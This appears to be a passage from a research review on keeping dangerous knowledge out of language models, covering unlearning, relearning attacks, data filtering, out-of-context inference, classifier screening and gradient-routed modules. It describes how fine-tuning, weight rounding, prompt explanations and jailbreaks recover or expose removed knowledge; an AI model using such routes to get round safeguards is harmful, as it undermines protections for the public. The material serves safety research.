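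Che and colleagues found that leading removal methods failed within 16 steps of fine-tuning, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models, trained on filtered data, withstood 10,000. The steps differed between the two studies, but a gap that large is hard to explain unless the knowledge was still present in the models Che and colleagues tested and absent from the filtered ones.

### What newer methods have changed

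Researchers have since proposed many methods that are harder to reverse. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports one of the better results. After a short attempt to restore Zephyr-7B's biology knowledge, a model treated with a standard method answered 63% of the WMDP questions correctly, about as many as it would have before unlearning. With the new method added, it answered 36%. However, the attempt used only 60 examples, while O'Brien and colleagues used more than 24,000 papers to test their filtered models. The result shows that the new method resists a casual attempt, but not whether it would resist a determined one.

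In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026), of the AI company Reflection, looked for a method that would remove a chosen ability, withstand tampering and leave related skills intact, but found none that did all three. They tested harmless subjects, such as capital cities and the programming language Perl, on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

One problem was that the results depended on how Proud and Fram asked the question. After their strongest RMU edits, models completing a sentence picked the right capital only 47% to 60% of the time. But when Proud and Fram asked the same models whether each candidate was correct, yes or no, the true answer ranked first every time. A developer that tested its model with only one kind of question could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone.

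Removing programming skill raised a different problem. Before unlearning, the model solved 93.9% of the Perl problems. In the run that Proud and Fram watched most closely, RMU lowered this score slowly at first, then from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. This leaves a developer very little time to stop after removing Perl but before damaging other languages. Changing only one layer made the decline gradual and spared the neighbouring languages in all five runs, but each of those models regained at least half of its lost performance from eight examples.

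An edit that works in the laboratory can weaken when the developer releases the model. Training software stores each weight with high precision, but developers usually publish a rounded copy. Rounding can erase any change smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight's value. In two early experiments, the rounded copies showed between a half and a seventh of the effect that Proud and Fram had measured during training, although a follow-up with more methods was inconclusive. Many people round models much further so that they run on an ordinary computer. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail under one common form of this rounding, so a user could restore dangerous knowledge without meaning to.

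If a developer knew where in the weights a fact was stored, they could delete it and leave everything else alone. Proud and Fram tried four ways of locating facts before removing them, and none clearly beat methods that skipped this step. They conclude that unlearning "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". Their models were small and their subjects harmless, so a larger model might behave differently, but nothing in the earlier work on biology suggests that removal would be easier.

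Several researchers working on better methods are also cautious. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which proposes one, warns that developers may trust unlearning too much as a complete guarantee. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) raises the possibility that methods applied after training have fundamental limits, so some kinds of knowledge will always remain recoverable.

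### Deleting examples and deleting an ability

Even a developer that could afford exact unlearning would have to decide what to delete, which Bogen and colleagues argue is difficult. The developer can find a particular paper about designing viruses and retrain without it. But a model might put together the ability to make a toxic molecule from many documents, most of them harmless. Bogen and colleagues note that school chemistry contains enough information to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. Deleting all school chemistry from the training data would be absurd, and deleting only some of it might leave the ability in place.

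An image generator called CommonCanvas illustrates the problem. Its developers trained it only on openly licensed pictures, which included none of Disney's own images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the training data included people's personal photographs in which the character appears. The model fully meets the standard of exact unlearning, since no official picture influenced its weights, but that would do little to satisfy Disney.

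In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, because a person who wants their data deleted can point to specific records. Dangerous abilities aren't confined to specific records. A model might rebuild a deleted ability from the harmless knowledge it kept, and much of the knowledge involved also has good uses. They add that removing one dangerous method could even lead a model to suggest another.

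These objections also apply to filtering, yet the filtered models trained by O'Brien and colleagues and by Rathi and Radford measurably lacked knowledge of the chosen subject, because the researchers had removed a broad range of training data. The objections are therefore strongest against narrow deletions and, as with filtering, against removing abilities that rest mostly on general skills.

Exact unlearning may also be too strict a standard. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may only require making knowledge hard enough to reach. Current methods fail this easier test as well, at least once someone has the weights, because recovering the knowledge takes so little work.

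### Training a fresh model from an unlearned one

The best evidence that unlearning can go deeper than behavior comes from Lee and colleagues. They first asked whether a model that behaves as if it never learned something is also slow to relearn it. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and another, the oracle, on the English text alone. Korean stood in for dangerous knowledge. Because they controlled the whole corpus, the oracle was a true example of exact unlearning.

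Lee and colleagues then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions until the two were almost indistinguishable on both Korean and English text. Judged by outputs alone, no approximate method could do better. But when they trained both models on Korean, the copy learned the language much faster than the oracle, because it had kept its knowledge of Korean and only learned to imitate a model that lacked it.

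A third model started from random weights and learned to copy the oracle in the same way. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The two copies behaved alike before relearning, so the difference in their relearning speed must have come from their initial weights.

Distillation trains a new model to copy another model's predictions. In practice nobody has an oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. The teacher's weights still contain the knowledge, but its predictions reveal little of it, and the new model learns only from those predictions. In some of the tests, the new models resisted relearning almost as well as models trained on perfectly filtered text. Results were worse with a poor teacher. In an arithmetic experiment, the unlearning method RMU damaged skills the teacher was meant to keep, and the model distilled from that teacher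 also resisted relearning less well than the others.

Starting from random weights is nearly as expensive as training from scratch, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model partially and then repairs it by distillation:

new starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

When α is 0, the model is unchanged, and when α and β are both 1, it is completely random. More damage makes the unlearning more robust, but the repair takes longer. At the strongest setting tested, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered text while using 60% to 80% of the computing. It also required labeling only 0.01% of the pretraining data as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it.

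These figures come from very small experiments. The language models had 100 million parameters and trained on 2 billion tokens, which would take about an hour on one H100 chip. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google. UNDO also made two unlearning methods more resistant in this test, but the model scored nearly 5% lower on MMLU, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a longer repair would fix the problem in a model of this size.

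UNDO also saves less computing than it seems to for a developer that has not yet trained its model. O'Brien and colleagues' filter added less than 1% to the computing for one training run. Training an unfiltered model, unlearning the subject and then using UNDO would take 160% to 180% of the computing for a single run. UNDO makes more sense for a developer that has already trained the original model, or one that can't build an accurate filter. It could also add little work for companies that distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones anyway, as many do, because they would only need to unlearn the subject in the large model first.

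Even if the method works perfectly at scale, it can remove no more knowledge than filtering the training data would have kept out, and the resulting model would be just as easy to retrain on public text.

### When unlearning is worth using

Unlearning is most useful for closed models, whose users can't access the weights. In Che and colleagues' tests, prompts alone recovered little from most of the unlearned models, and almost nothing from the one with circuit breaking. The company still has to keep the weights from leaking, and it should be careful about selling fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers change the weights. One test before launch is not enough, because the evidence reviewed in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) doesn't establish whether knowledge stays gone after later updates, or once a model is connected to memory and search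 tools.

A developer can also combine unlearning with other safeguards, including filtering and, on a closed model, screening of the answers. Circuit breaking, for example, limited what O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model could do with information in its prompt. Barez and colleagues caution that safeguards can interfere with one another and that the damage to a model's general performance can add up, so a developer needs to test the combination as well as each part.

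Finally, unlearning may be the only affordable way to fix a mistake. If a developer discovers, after spending millions of dollars on training, that its filter missed dangerous text, it can suppress the knowledge within days and filter out the text before training the next model. This is a reasonable temporary repair for a closed model, because the company can replace the old version for every user at once. But if the weights are already public, people can keep using the original.

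## Can a model use or work out what it was never taught?

Even if a developer filters its corpus so well that a model learns nothing about a dangerous subject, the model could still help with that subject in two ways. A user or a search tool could give it the missing text, or the model could infer the missing knowledge from what it did learn. Experiments clearly show that models can use text they are given. It is less clear whether they can infer what a developer removed, because experiments on this have had conflicting results and nearly all of them used models much weaker than today's best.

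### Telling the model

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) explains the first route with an example about animals. A model builds three animals from simple features. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer doesn't want the model to discuss tigers, and removes the concept as thoroughly as if the model had never come across it. But the model still has the concepts of cats, size and stripes, which it needs for the other animals. A user can therefore restore the tiger by explaining in one sentence that it is a big, striped cat.

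Shumailov and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, call this "ununlearning". In simplified form, their claim is:

unlearned model (explanation + question) ≈ original model (question)

The example assumes perfect removal, so a better filter or unlearning method would not help. The developer could also remove size and stripes, but then the model would no longer understand zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer has to screen prompts and answers as well. They expect screening to be imperfect too, since whether a request is harmful can depend on context. Even a refusal to describe one chemical recipe can reveal to the user which recipe is worth looking for.

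*UnUnlearning* reports no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test supports its argument, since their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Neither work measures how much text a user would need to supply for a long project. One sentence can explain what a tiger is, but a subject that people study for years might take many textbooks, and the user would have to know which ones.

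### When the user could have looked it up

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could find any passage a search tool can find. This is a good reply when the missing piece is a single fact on one page, because the model then saves the user only a few minutes of reading.

That reply is weak when the answer is spread over hundreds of documents, none of which is much use alone. *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (Breen, 2026) describes using two of that autumn's leading models to trace alchemical knowledge and decode seventeenth-century letters. Breen, a historian, thinks such models could now produce numerous advances in historical knowledge, which was not true even a year earlier. They can search large collections on their own, in several languages and across specialisms. They do best when the sources are digitised and somebody can clearly prove or disprove the result.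 Any historian could have read the same sources, but few have the time or know all the languages.

A developer can remove a document before training, but if the corpus is public, a research agent (a model that plans and carries out a series of searches) can later find the document there.

The reply also fails for a novice who can't understand the passage, and for one whose experiment has gone wrong. The second novice often doesn't know what to search for without first diagnosing the problem. An experienced colleague would recognise the problem from a description, and a well-informed model might too.

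However, a filtered model is also likely to be worse at these tasks. To explain a passage or diagnose a fault, a model needs background that the passage doesn't contain, and a broad filter removes much of it. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model, which misidentified bone cysts as bacteria, would probably be a bad medical tutor even with a textbook in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models the right abstract, so their test doesn't show whether a filtered model could have found it.

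*InquiTree* (2026) provides some evidence that research agents depend on what their models learned in training. It reports that agents faltered on scientific problems from papers published after their models' training data ended. The test pool had only 30 papers, some of the cutoff dates were estimates, and the models predate those that impressed Breen. If this pattern holds for newer models, filtering would keep some of its value even when the user has a search tool.

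### The unknown city

The second route is for the model to infer a dangerous fact without the user's help. This could happen if a developer removed every statement of the fact from the training data but left clues to it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with geography in *Connecting the Dots*.

The researchers gave five well-known cities meaningless labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on thousands of short questions and answers about the distance and direction between each labelled city and other places. One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres, which puts the city somewhere on a circle of that radius around Sydney. A second distance, from another city, normally narrows this to two points, and a third rules out one of them. No single example was enough to identify Paris, and they used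 only places at least 2,000 kilometres away so that the model couldn't identify a city from a nearby place.

After training on 5,045 examples per city, the model had to identify the city behind each label. Its training had included no questions of that kind about the labelled cities, and its prompt contained none of the distances. It named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. It could also answer questions that depended on the city's country, such as which food was common there.

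The model had apparently worked out the locations during training. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 and didn't let it reason in writing, it essentially failed. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared them. In another task, models learned from individual coin flips whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Distinguishing those two rates with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.

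This result is worrying for filtering, but the experiment made the task easier than it would be in practice. The model had thousands of clues in a consistent format, where a person with a map would need only a handful. It had also already learned about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it. A model trained on a filtered corpus would have to find its clues among trillions of irrelevant tokens, and might have to work out something it had never encountered. Performance was unreliable on harder versions of even these simple tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

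### Two facts that stay apart

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, got a much more negative result on a problem that looks easier. They invented people with birth years between 1991 and 2010 and fine-tuned models until they could recall more than 90% of the taught facts. The models then had to combine two of those facts. For example, a model taught that one person was born in 2000 and that another was born in the same year had to give the second person's birth year.

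The table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2.

| What the model had to work out | Guessing | Both facts learned in training | Both facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two people were born in the same year, from their birth years | 50% | 50.8% | 100% |
| A person's birth year, from someone born in the same year | 5% | 5.0% | 100% |
| Whether two people were born in the same year, from a third born in the same year as both | 50% | 50.5% | 89.3% |

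The model did the reasoning almost perfectly when both facts were in its prompt, but it couldn't do it with facts stored in its weights. Neither placing the two facts next to each other in the training text nor training on worked examples helped much. Teaching the model to write out the relevant facts before answering helped when those facts were birth years, but not when they were relationships between people. Other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters had similar trouble.

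The two experiments differ in what the training rewarded. Working out that City 50337 is Paris improves the prediction of every distance in the training set, so training pushes the model towards that conclusion. In the other experiment, a model can learn that two people were born in the same year without working out which year. If this explanation is right, a model is more likely to infer a removed fact when the fact would help it predict a lot of the remaining text. A general principle of chemistry may help that much, but one step in an obscure procedure is much less likely to.

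GPT-4o, a stronger model than GPT-3.5, has also given patchy results. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, taught it the names and habits of three invented chatbots, then showed it conversations in the style of one of them. It could often name the chatbot that always replied in German, but it struggled to name the one that gave wrong yes-or-no answers and the one that favoured words beginning with vowels. It was better at describing how they behaved.

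### Facts that cross from another language

A filter might remove a fact in one language and miss it in another. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured how much factual knowledge then transfers between the languages. They took a small model trained on English, trained it further on Persian text with selected facts removed, and tested it in Persian on 500 facts, such as Einstein's death in Princeton. Each question had five possible answers, with the wrong ones chosen to be plausible.

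The scores below count only facts that the model got right in English.

| Persian training text | Also right in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| Every sentence naming the subject removed | 39.9% |
| Only sentences containing both subject and answer removed | 48.9% |
| Complete | 59.7% |

Training on the complete Persian text raised the score by 32 points. Training on text that never mentioned the subjects raised it by 12, so some knowledge transferred from English, but most did not. The smaller gain came from the missing facts and had little to do with the smaller amount of text. When Oji and colleagues removed a similar amount of text at random but kept the sentences about these subjects, the model's overall accuracy in Persian barely changed.

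Facts about famous subjects transferred much better than facts about obscure ones. Facts about people and places with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English corpus hardly transferred at all, while the score was around 50% for subjects with between 100,000 and 10 million mentions. Specialised dangerous knowledge is more like the obscure subjects, so it may not transfer easily either. However, the model had only 572 million parameters, and English and Persian don't share a script, which probably makes transfer harder.

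Weak transfer between languages gives little protection. If a filter removes a subject in English but misses it in Persian, a user can ask the question in Persian and translate the answer. A developer therefore has to filter every language the model trains on.

The third row of the table also shows the risk of filtering too narrowly. Deleting only the sentences that stated a fact left much of the knowledge in place, perhaps because the subject and the answer often appeared in neighbouring sentences. GPT-2's basic French had a similar source, since the quoted phrases were real French accidentally included in its English corpus. In a large corpus, it is hard to tell whether a model worked something out or learned it from a passage that the filter missed.

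### Models that stop in 1930

To test safely whether a model can work out what it was never taught, researchers can train it only on text written before a cutoff date. Everything discovered after that date then counts as withheld knowledge, and none of it has to be secret.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the largest such model that its developers knew of in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. To test whether models trained on text from before the digital computer could learn to program, the developers gave them a few example Python programs and allowed 100 attempts at each new problem.

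The models solved some of the problems. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, talkie was given a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Models trained on modern web text did far better, but the old-text models improved slowly with size. The result is evidence for both routes, because the models relied on examples in the prompt and reasoned a little beyond them.

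Discovering new science has proved much harder. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a newspaper article based on reporting by *Nature*, describes several such attempts. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and described to it experiments that had led physicists to quantum theory. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the right idea, but it mostly failed and imitated the scientific language of its period without seeming to understand it.

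We can infer little about the best current models from these failures, because a model trained on so little text would be weak at physics whatever its cutoff date. Old text also contains errors, because software has to read it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that training on the uncorrected output was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model to match GPT-3.5. Unless someone finds far more, this kind of test may never be possible with a model as capable as today's leading ones.

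Successes would be hard to interpret too, because modern knowledge leaks into the training data. Some documents carry the wrong date, and some old books have modern introductions. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove anachronistic documents, but talkie could still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for leaks that uses questions about 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about an event after the model's cutoff suggests a leak. Without such a test, researchers could credit a model with working out something that was in a modern footnote in its training data.

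### Rebuilding what the filter removed

Some critics of filtering think a sufficiently capable model could rebuild the missing knowledge from general science, much as Bogen and colleagues warned about school chemistry. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a model that has never seen the word "bomb". A user could describe an explosive's properties without naming it, and a model with enough chemistry and reasoning skill could work out the rest. News stories, fiction and ordinary engineering texts would give it more hints.

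Defenders of filtering can point out that real filtered models haven't worked out what was removed from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues' models were trained on plenty of general science, yet scored at chance on the strictest version of the biology test. If general science were enough, they should have worked out at least some of the answers.

But that test gave the models little opportunity to work out what they hadn't been taught, because it didn't let them reason at length before answering. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that this matters, since their models could sometimes combine facts only after writing them out. The scores show that the models couldn't recall the knowledge immediately, but a better reasoner might still have been able to reconstruct it quickly.

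The filtered models were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters where the sizes are public. Hu and colleagues' negative results come from models with 7 to 13 billion. The best evidence that models can infer unstated facts comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 did better. OpenAI has not published the size of either model. This pattern fits the idea that inference improves as models become more capable, but it falls well short of proving it.

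In *LLMs can't jump* (January 2026), Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that language models face a structural limit. The paper separates deduction, which draws out the consequences of known premises, from abduction, which proposes a new premise to explain something puzzling. In Zahavy's view, a modern model given Einstein's starting assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity, but no language model could have come up with those assumptions. An experiment that Zhang describes seems to fit this view. A model trained on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity produced a different, wrong law for each system.

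Even if Zahavy is right, the limit offers little protection here. Rebuilding knowledge that a filter removed rarely requires a conceptual leap like Einstein's, because other people have already made the leap, and its premises are often still in the textbooks. The task mostly requires combining known ideas, which AI systems have become very good at. In May 2026, as Zhang reports, an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT who worked on the planetary experiment, called the proof a real conceptual advance that went beyond brute-force search, and added that it drew together ideas already in the mathematical literature. An attacker would want a filtered model to combine existing ideas in this way, more than to make a leap like Einstein's.

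There are two reasons not to apply this result directly to dangerous biology. The model that disproved the conjecture could draw on existing mathematics, whereas a broad filter removes related literature along with the dangerous part. A model can also derive a theorem and check the proof without a laboratory, but much of biology consists of measurements that nobody could have predicted. If a filter removes every record of such a measurement from the training data, the model has to look it up or wait for someone to repeat the experiment.

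Re-derivation is therefore probably a more immediate problem for filters aimed at cybersecurity. A model can test an attack on software by running it, which gives the kind of clear answer that Breen found these systems need. Chemistry may lie in between, since theory predicts some reactions well and others badly.

A proper test would involve training two leading models, one of them on data that leaves out a harmless branch of science, and giving both plenty of time to reason about that branch. This would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The closest attempt is OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, which had no unfiltered model for comparison.

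## What does withholding knowledge cost, and can some users keep it?

A broad filter protects better than a narrow one, partly because it also removes background knowledge from which a model might infer the dangerous details. But doctors, vaccine developers and students need the same background. Most of the harm from withholding it falls on them, which is one reason Anthropic prefers other safeguards.

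### Narrow filters and wide ones

If a developer removes only documents that openly discuss making weapons, hardly any honest user will miss them. But much of what an attacker would need is ordinary laboratory science, published in thousands of papers written for other purposes. Widening the filter to catch those papers makes the model less useful to honest biologists as well as attackers, because no classifier can separate the harmful and legitimate uses of the same page. Roland and colleagues give the example of vaccine manufacturing, which draws on some of the same knowledge as biological weapons.

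A more precise filter removes less harmless knowledge. Rathi and Radford preserved more of a model's biology knowledge by removing medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. But precision only helps when the harmless and dangerous knowledge are expressed in different words.

Chen and colleagues found that performance on harmless chemistry and biology fell most when their filter was too aggressive. They say it is an open question how precisely developers can target harmful information when some of it is dual-use. They measured usefulness in chemistry and biology with exam questions, many of which a model can answer from textbooks, so a filter could remove much of what a working virologist wants to ask about without lowering the score.

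### Wei and O'Brien

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X in 2026 why the company had decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Wei acknowledged that filtering's main attraction is that a model without the knowledge can't reveal it, even if someone steals the weights or finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards). But removing only text directly about these weapons had a fairly small effect on the abilities of Anthropic's models, and broader filtering gave mixed results. More research might have improved those results, Wei wrote, but Anthropic would probably have had to remove so much biology and chemistry that its models became much less useful for science. Wei was not convinced that the reduction in risk would justify this.

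Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research. Anthropic had tried filtering what its models could find with their tools, but this did not give it enough assurance.

Chen and colleagues reported a 33% reduction, which sounds more optimistic, but it was a drop of only 2.9 percentage points, so Wei could fairly call it small.

Kyle O'Brien, who helped lead the experiments on filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models, replied in a personal capacity that Wei had left out most of what outsiders would need to judge the claim. Wei had not said whether Anthropic used a simple word list or a filter with several stages, or whether it tested textbook recall or practical tasks. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had run all of these experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

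O'Brien also thought a developer could avoid much of the damage to harmless knowledge by replacing the removed documents with extra general biology. In O'Brien's experience, this recovered most of the loss. The filtered models' score on college-level biology questions hardly fell.

This is a good answer to the worry that a filter will make a model bad at biology in general, but a weaker answer to Wei's worry about science, because extra general biology can't replace the specialised papers the filter removed. A student would probably notice little difference, but a virologist might find the model useless for work.

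Wei's point about research tools doesn't depend on the undisclosed experiments. Because a search tool can supply what a filter removed, the developer still has to screen what the model reads and writes. A good enough screen would also stop an unfiltered model from revealing the material, so the filter would add little. But Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. If someone gets past the screen, a filtered model can reveal less of the material from its own knowledge.

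O'Brien's strongest point is that a developer can't rely on screening once it has released a model's weights. Wei was explaining a choice about models that Anthropic runs on its own computers, so each could be right about the models they had in mind.

### What screening costs

Anthropic's preferred safeguard has drawbacks too. Its Constitutional Classifiers are language models that screen requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. An early prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks but also refused many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an updated version increased refusals by only 0.38% and required a moderate amount of extra computing. This average doesn't show how much particular users are affected, since the classifiers presumably block biologists much more often than people asking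 for recipes.

In a public test of earlier classifiers for chemical weapons, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight, each taking an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) points out that the deployed classifiers may be easier to beat, because they are smaller and are meant to block fewer harmless requests.

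Rathi and Radford reasonably describe relying on safeguards that leave dangerous knowledge in the model as a perpetual cat-and-mouse game. But Anthropic can often fix a weakness in its classifiers within one to ten days, whereas a developer that finds a gap in its training filter has to train another model or suppress the knowledge with unlearning.

Classifiers also let a company block some users less than others. Under Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an organisation can get an exemption from some of the blocking if it already has a relationship with Anthropic and passes checks on its legitimacy, security and past conduct. Anthropic keeps monitoring these users and can switch the classifiers back on. A large drug company could probably qualify fairly easily, but a student or a new laboratory might not.

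### What Anthropic has disclosed about its own filtering

One commenter on the exchange wrote that Anthropic had already filtered some weapons-related text out of the training data for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The aim was supposedly to keep the model below the threshold at which Anthropic's policy requires the stricter safeguards known as AI Safety Level 3.

Anthropic's published description of the training data neither confirms this nor rules it out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including removing duplicates and classification. That description could fit a filter for weapons text or one for junk pages. Anthropic doesn't mention a weapons filter in its account of the model's weapons tests or in its table of the measures it took to meet the stricter standard.

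If Anthropic did filter the data, the filter did not keep the model clearly below the threshold, which is the point at which a model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or use such weapons. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had judged that an increase of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that a fivefold increase would add significant risk. Although all the participants made critical mistakes, Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards and adopted them as a precaution.

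Another test had 33 questions about dangerous knowledge. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 and an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, beat them on 18, although Opus 4 was clearly better at long virology tasks. A training filter could produce this pattern, but a one-question difference is very weak evidence, especially as Anthropic considers the scoring unreliable. The models also had search tools in Anthropic's knowledge tests, so they could have looked up some of what a filter had removed.

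Anthropic has not become more specific since. Its *Transparency Hub* entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5, from September 2026, again refers to cleaning and filtering in general terms.

### A general model and a specialist one

If a few scientists need knowledge of a subject and nearly everyone else can do without it, a developer could give the two groups different models. O'Brien suggested training one model on filtered text, then making two versions of it. More than 99% of users would get the general version, which might know about as much biology as a first-year doctoral student. The developer would make the specialist version by training a copy further on the filtered-out text and any other sensitive material. Only people who had registered in advance, such as biologists, could use it.

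Filtered knowledge takes little training to restore. This is the main weakness of a filtered open-weight model, but it helps a developer who wants some users to keep the knowledge, because the developer already has the removed documents and only needs to do some extra training.

A practical drawback of this plan is that the company has to keep a second large model running for relatively few users. If it restricted several subjects, it would need several specialist models, and someone who worked on both virology and computer security would need another version.

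### Modules that a developer can switch off

Roland and colleagues try to fit all of these versions into a single model, using a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Most of them work at a company called AE Studio, but two work at Anthropic, which also provided computing for the larger experiments. Some people at Anthropic evidently still think controlling what a model knows is worth studying.

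Each layer of a standard language model contains a large block of processing units. GRAM keeps this block, called the core, and adds a much smaller module beside it for each restricted subject. The layer then adds together the outputs of whichever parts are on. With four subjects, the calculation is:

layer output = core(x) + m₁ × virology(x) + m₂ × cybersecurity(x) + m₃ × nuclear(x) + m₄ × code(x)

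Here x is the input to the layer, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

The training software concentrates knowledge of a subject in its module by controlling which weights may change. When the model trains on a batch of virology papers, both the core and the virology module contribute to the prediction. The software always updates the module's weights, but it updates the core's only about half the time, at random. The other modules are off, and their weights don't change.

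Every batch of ordinary text updates the core. In about a fifth of these batches, the software also switches on one module at random, so that the core works both with and without the modules.

After training, the company can remove a subject by setting its m to 0. The module then has no effect on the model's answers. A user can't turn it back on with a prompt, because the company's software sets m.

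Roland and colleagues first tried this on a tiny model trained on two million children's stories, with four restricted topics, including encounters with aliens. They gave the model the start of a story in which a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise outside. The boy finds a small, glowing alien when the alien module is on, and sees tiny robots working in the fields when it is off.

The table compares GRAM with three alternatives. A score of 0.78 means the model predicted the stories as well as an ordinary model, trained on everything, did after 78% of its training. The specialist copies are close to what O'Brien proposed.

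| Method | Unrestricted stories | Restricted topics kept | Restricted topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| General model with specialist copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The scores for removed topics look high because a story about aliens is mostly like any other children's story. More importantly, GRAM did about as well as filtering, including after someone had tried to restore the topics. Fine-tuning undid nearly all of the unlearning.

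Roland and colleagues also tested how letting the core learn from restricted text affects the model. When the core never learned from the restricted stories, the score on removed topics fell to 0.69, but the model also did worse on everything else. When the core always learned from them, its score on unrestricted stories rose from 0.90 to 0.97, and the score on removed topics rose to 0.89. A developer using GRAM therefore still has to trade usefulness against removal, much as when setting a filter's threshold.

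#### Four real subjects

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and programs in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The general papers taught the core what a scientific paper looks like, so that the comparison would mostly measure knowledge of the subject.

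GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering. With filtering, a developer would need five training runs to offer five versions of a model, one with no restricted subjects and four with one subject each. With GRAM, the developer would need only one run. The modules also work in combination, so four of them allow 16 versions.

Specialist copies also avoid most of the computation that extra runs require, and in this experiment they performed about as well. A variant that needs less computation keeps one general model and trains a small add-on for each subject. It matched GRAM when one add-on was in use but generally got worse with several, so GRAM's advantage is mainly for users who need more than one restricted subject.

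GRAM also worked much better than filtering when labels were missing. In the test with only half of the training text labelled, where filtering had achieved little, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, against 0.85 for the filtered models. GRAM switches on every module for unlabelled text and trains them all. The researchers suspect that a module that already specialises in virology absorbs most of the knowledge in an unlabelled virology paper, so switching it off removes that knowledge as well.

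This may be more valuable than the saving in computing, because nobody can label a web corpus perfectly. But the experiment withheld labels from half of the text regardless of content, which probably made the unlabelled half easier for the modules to recognise. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document, such as those with unusual vocabulary.

#### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

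To test whether the method works on larger models, Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM's results were close to filtering's at every size, and its effect on the removed subjects also grew with model size. Fine-tuning undid less of this effect in larger models.

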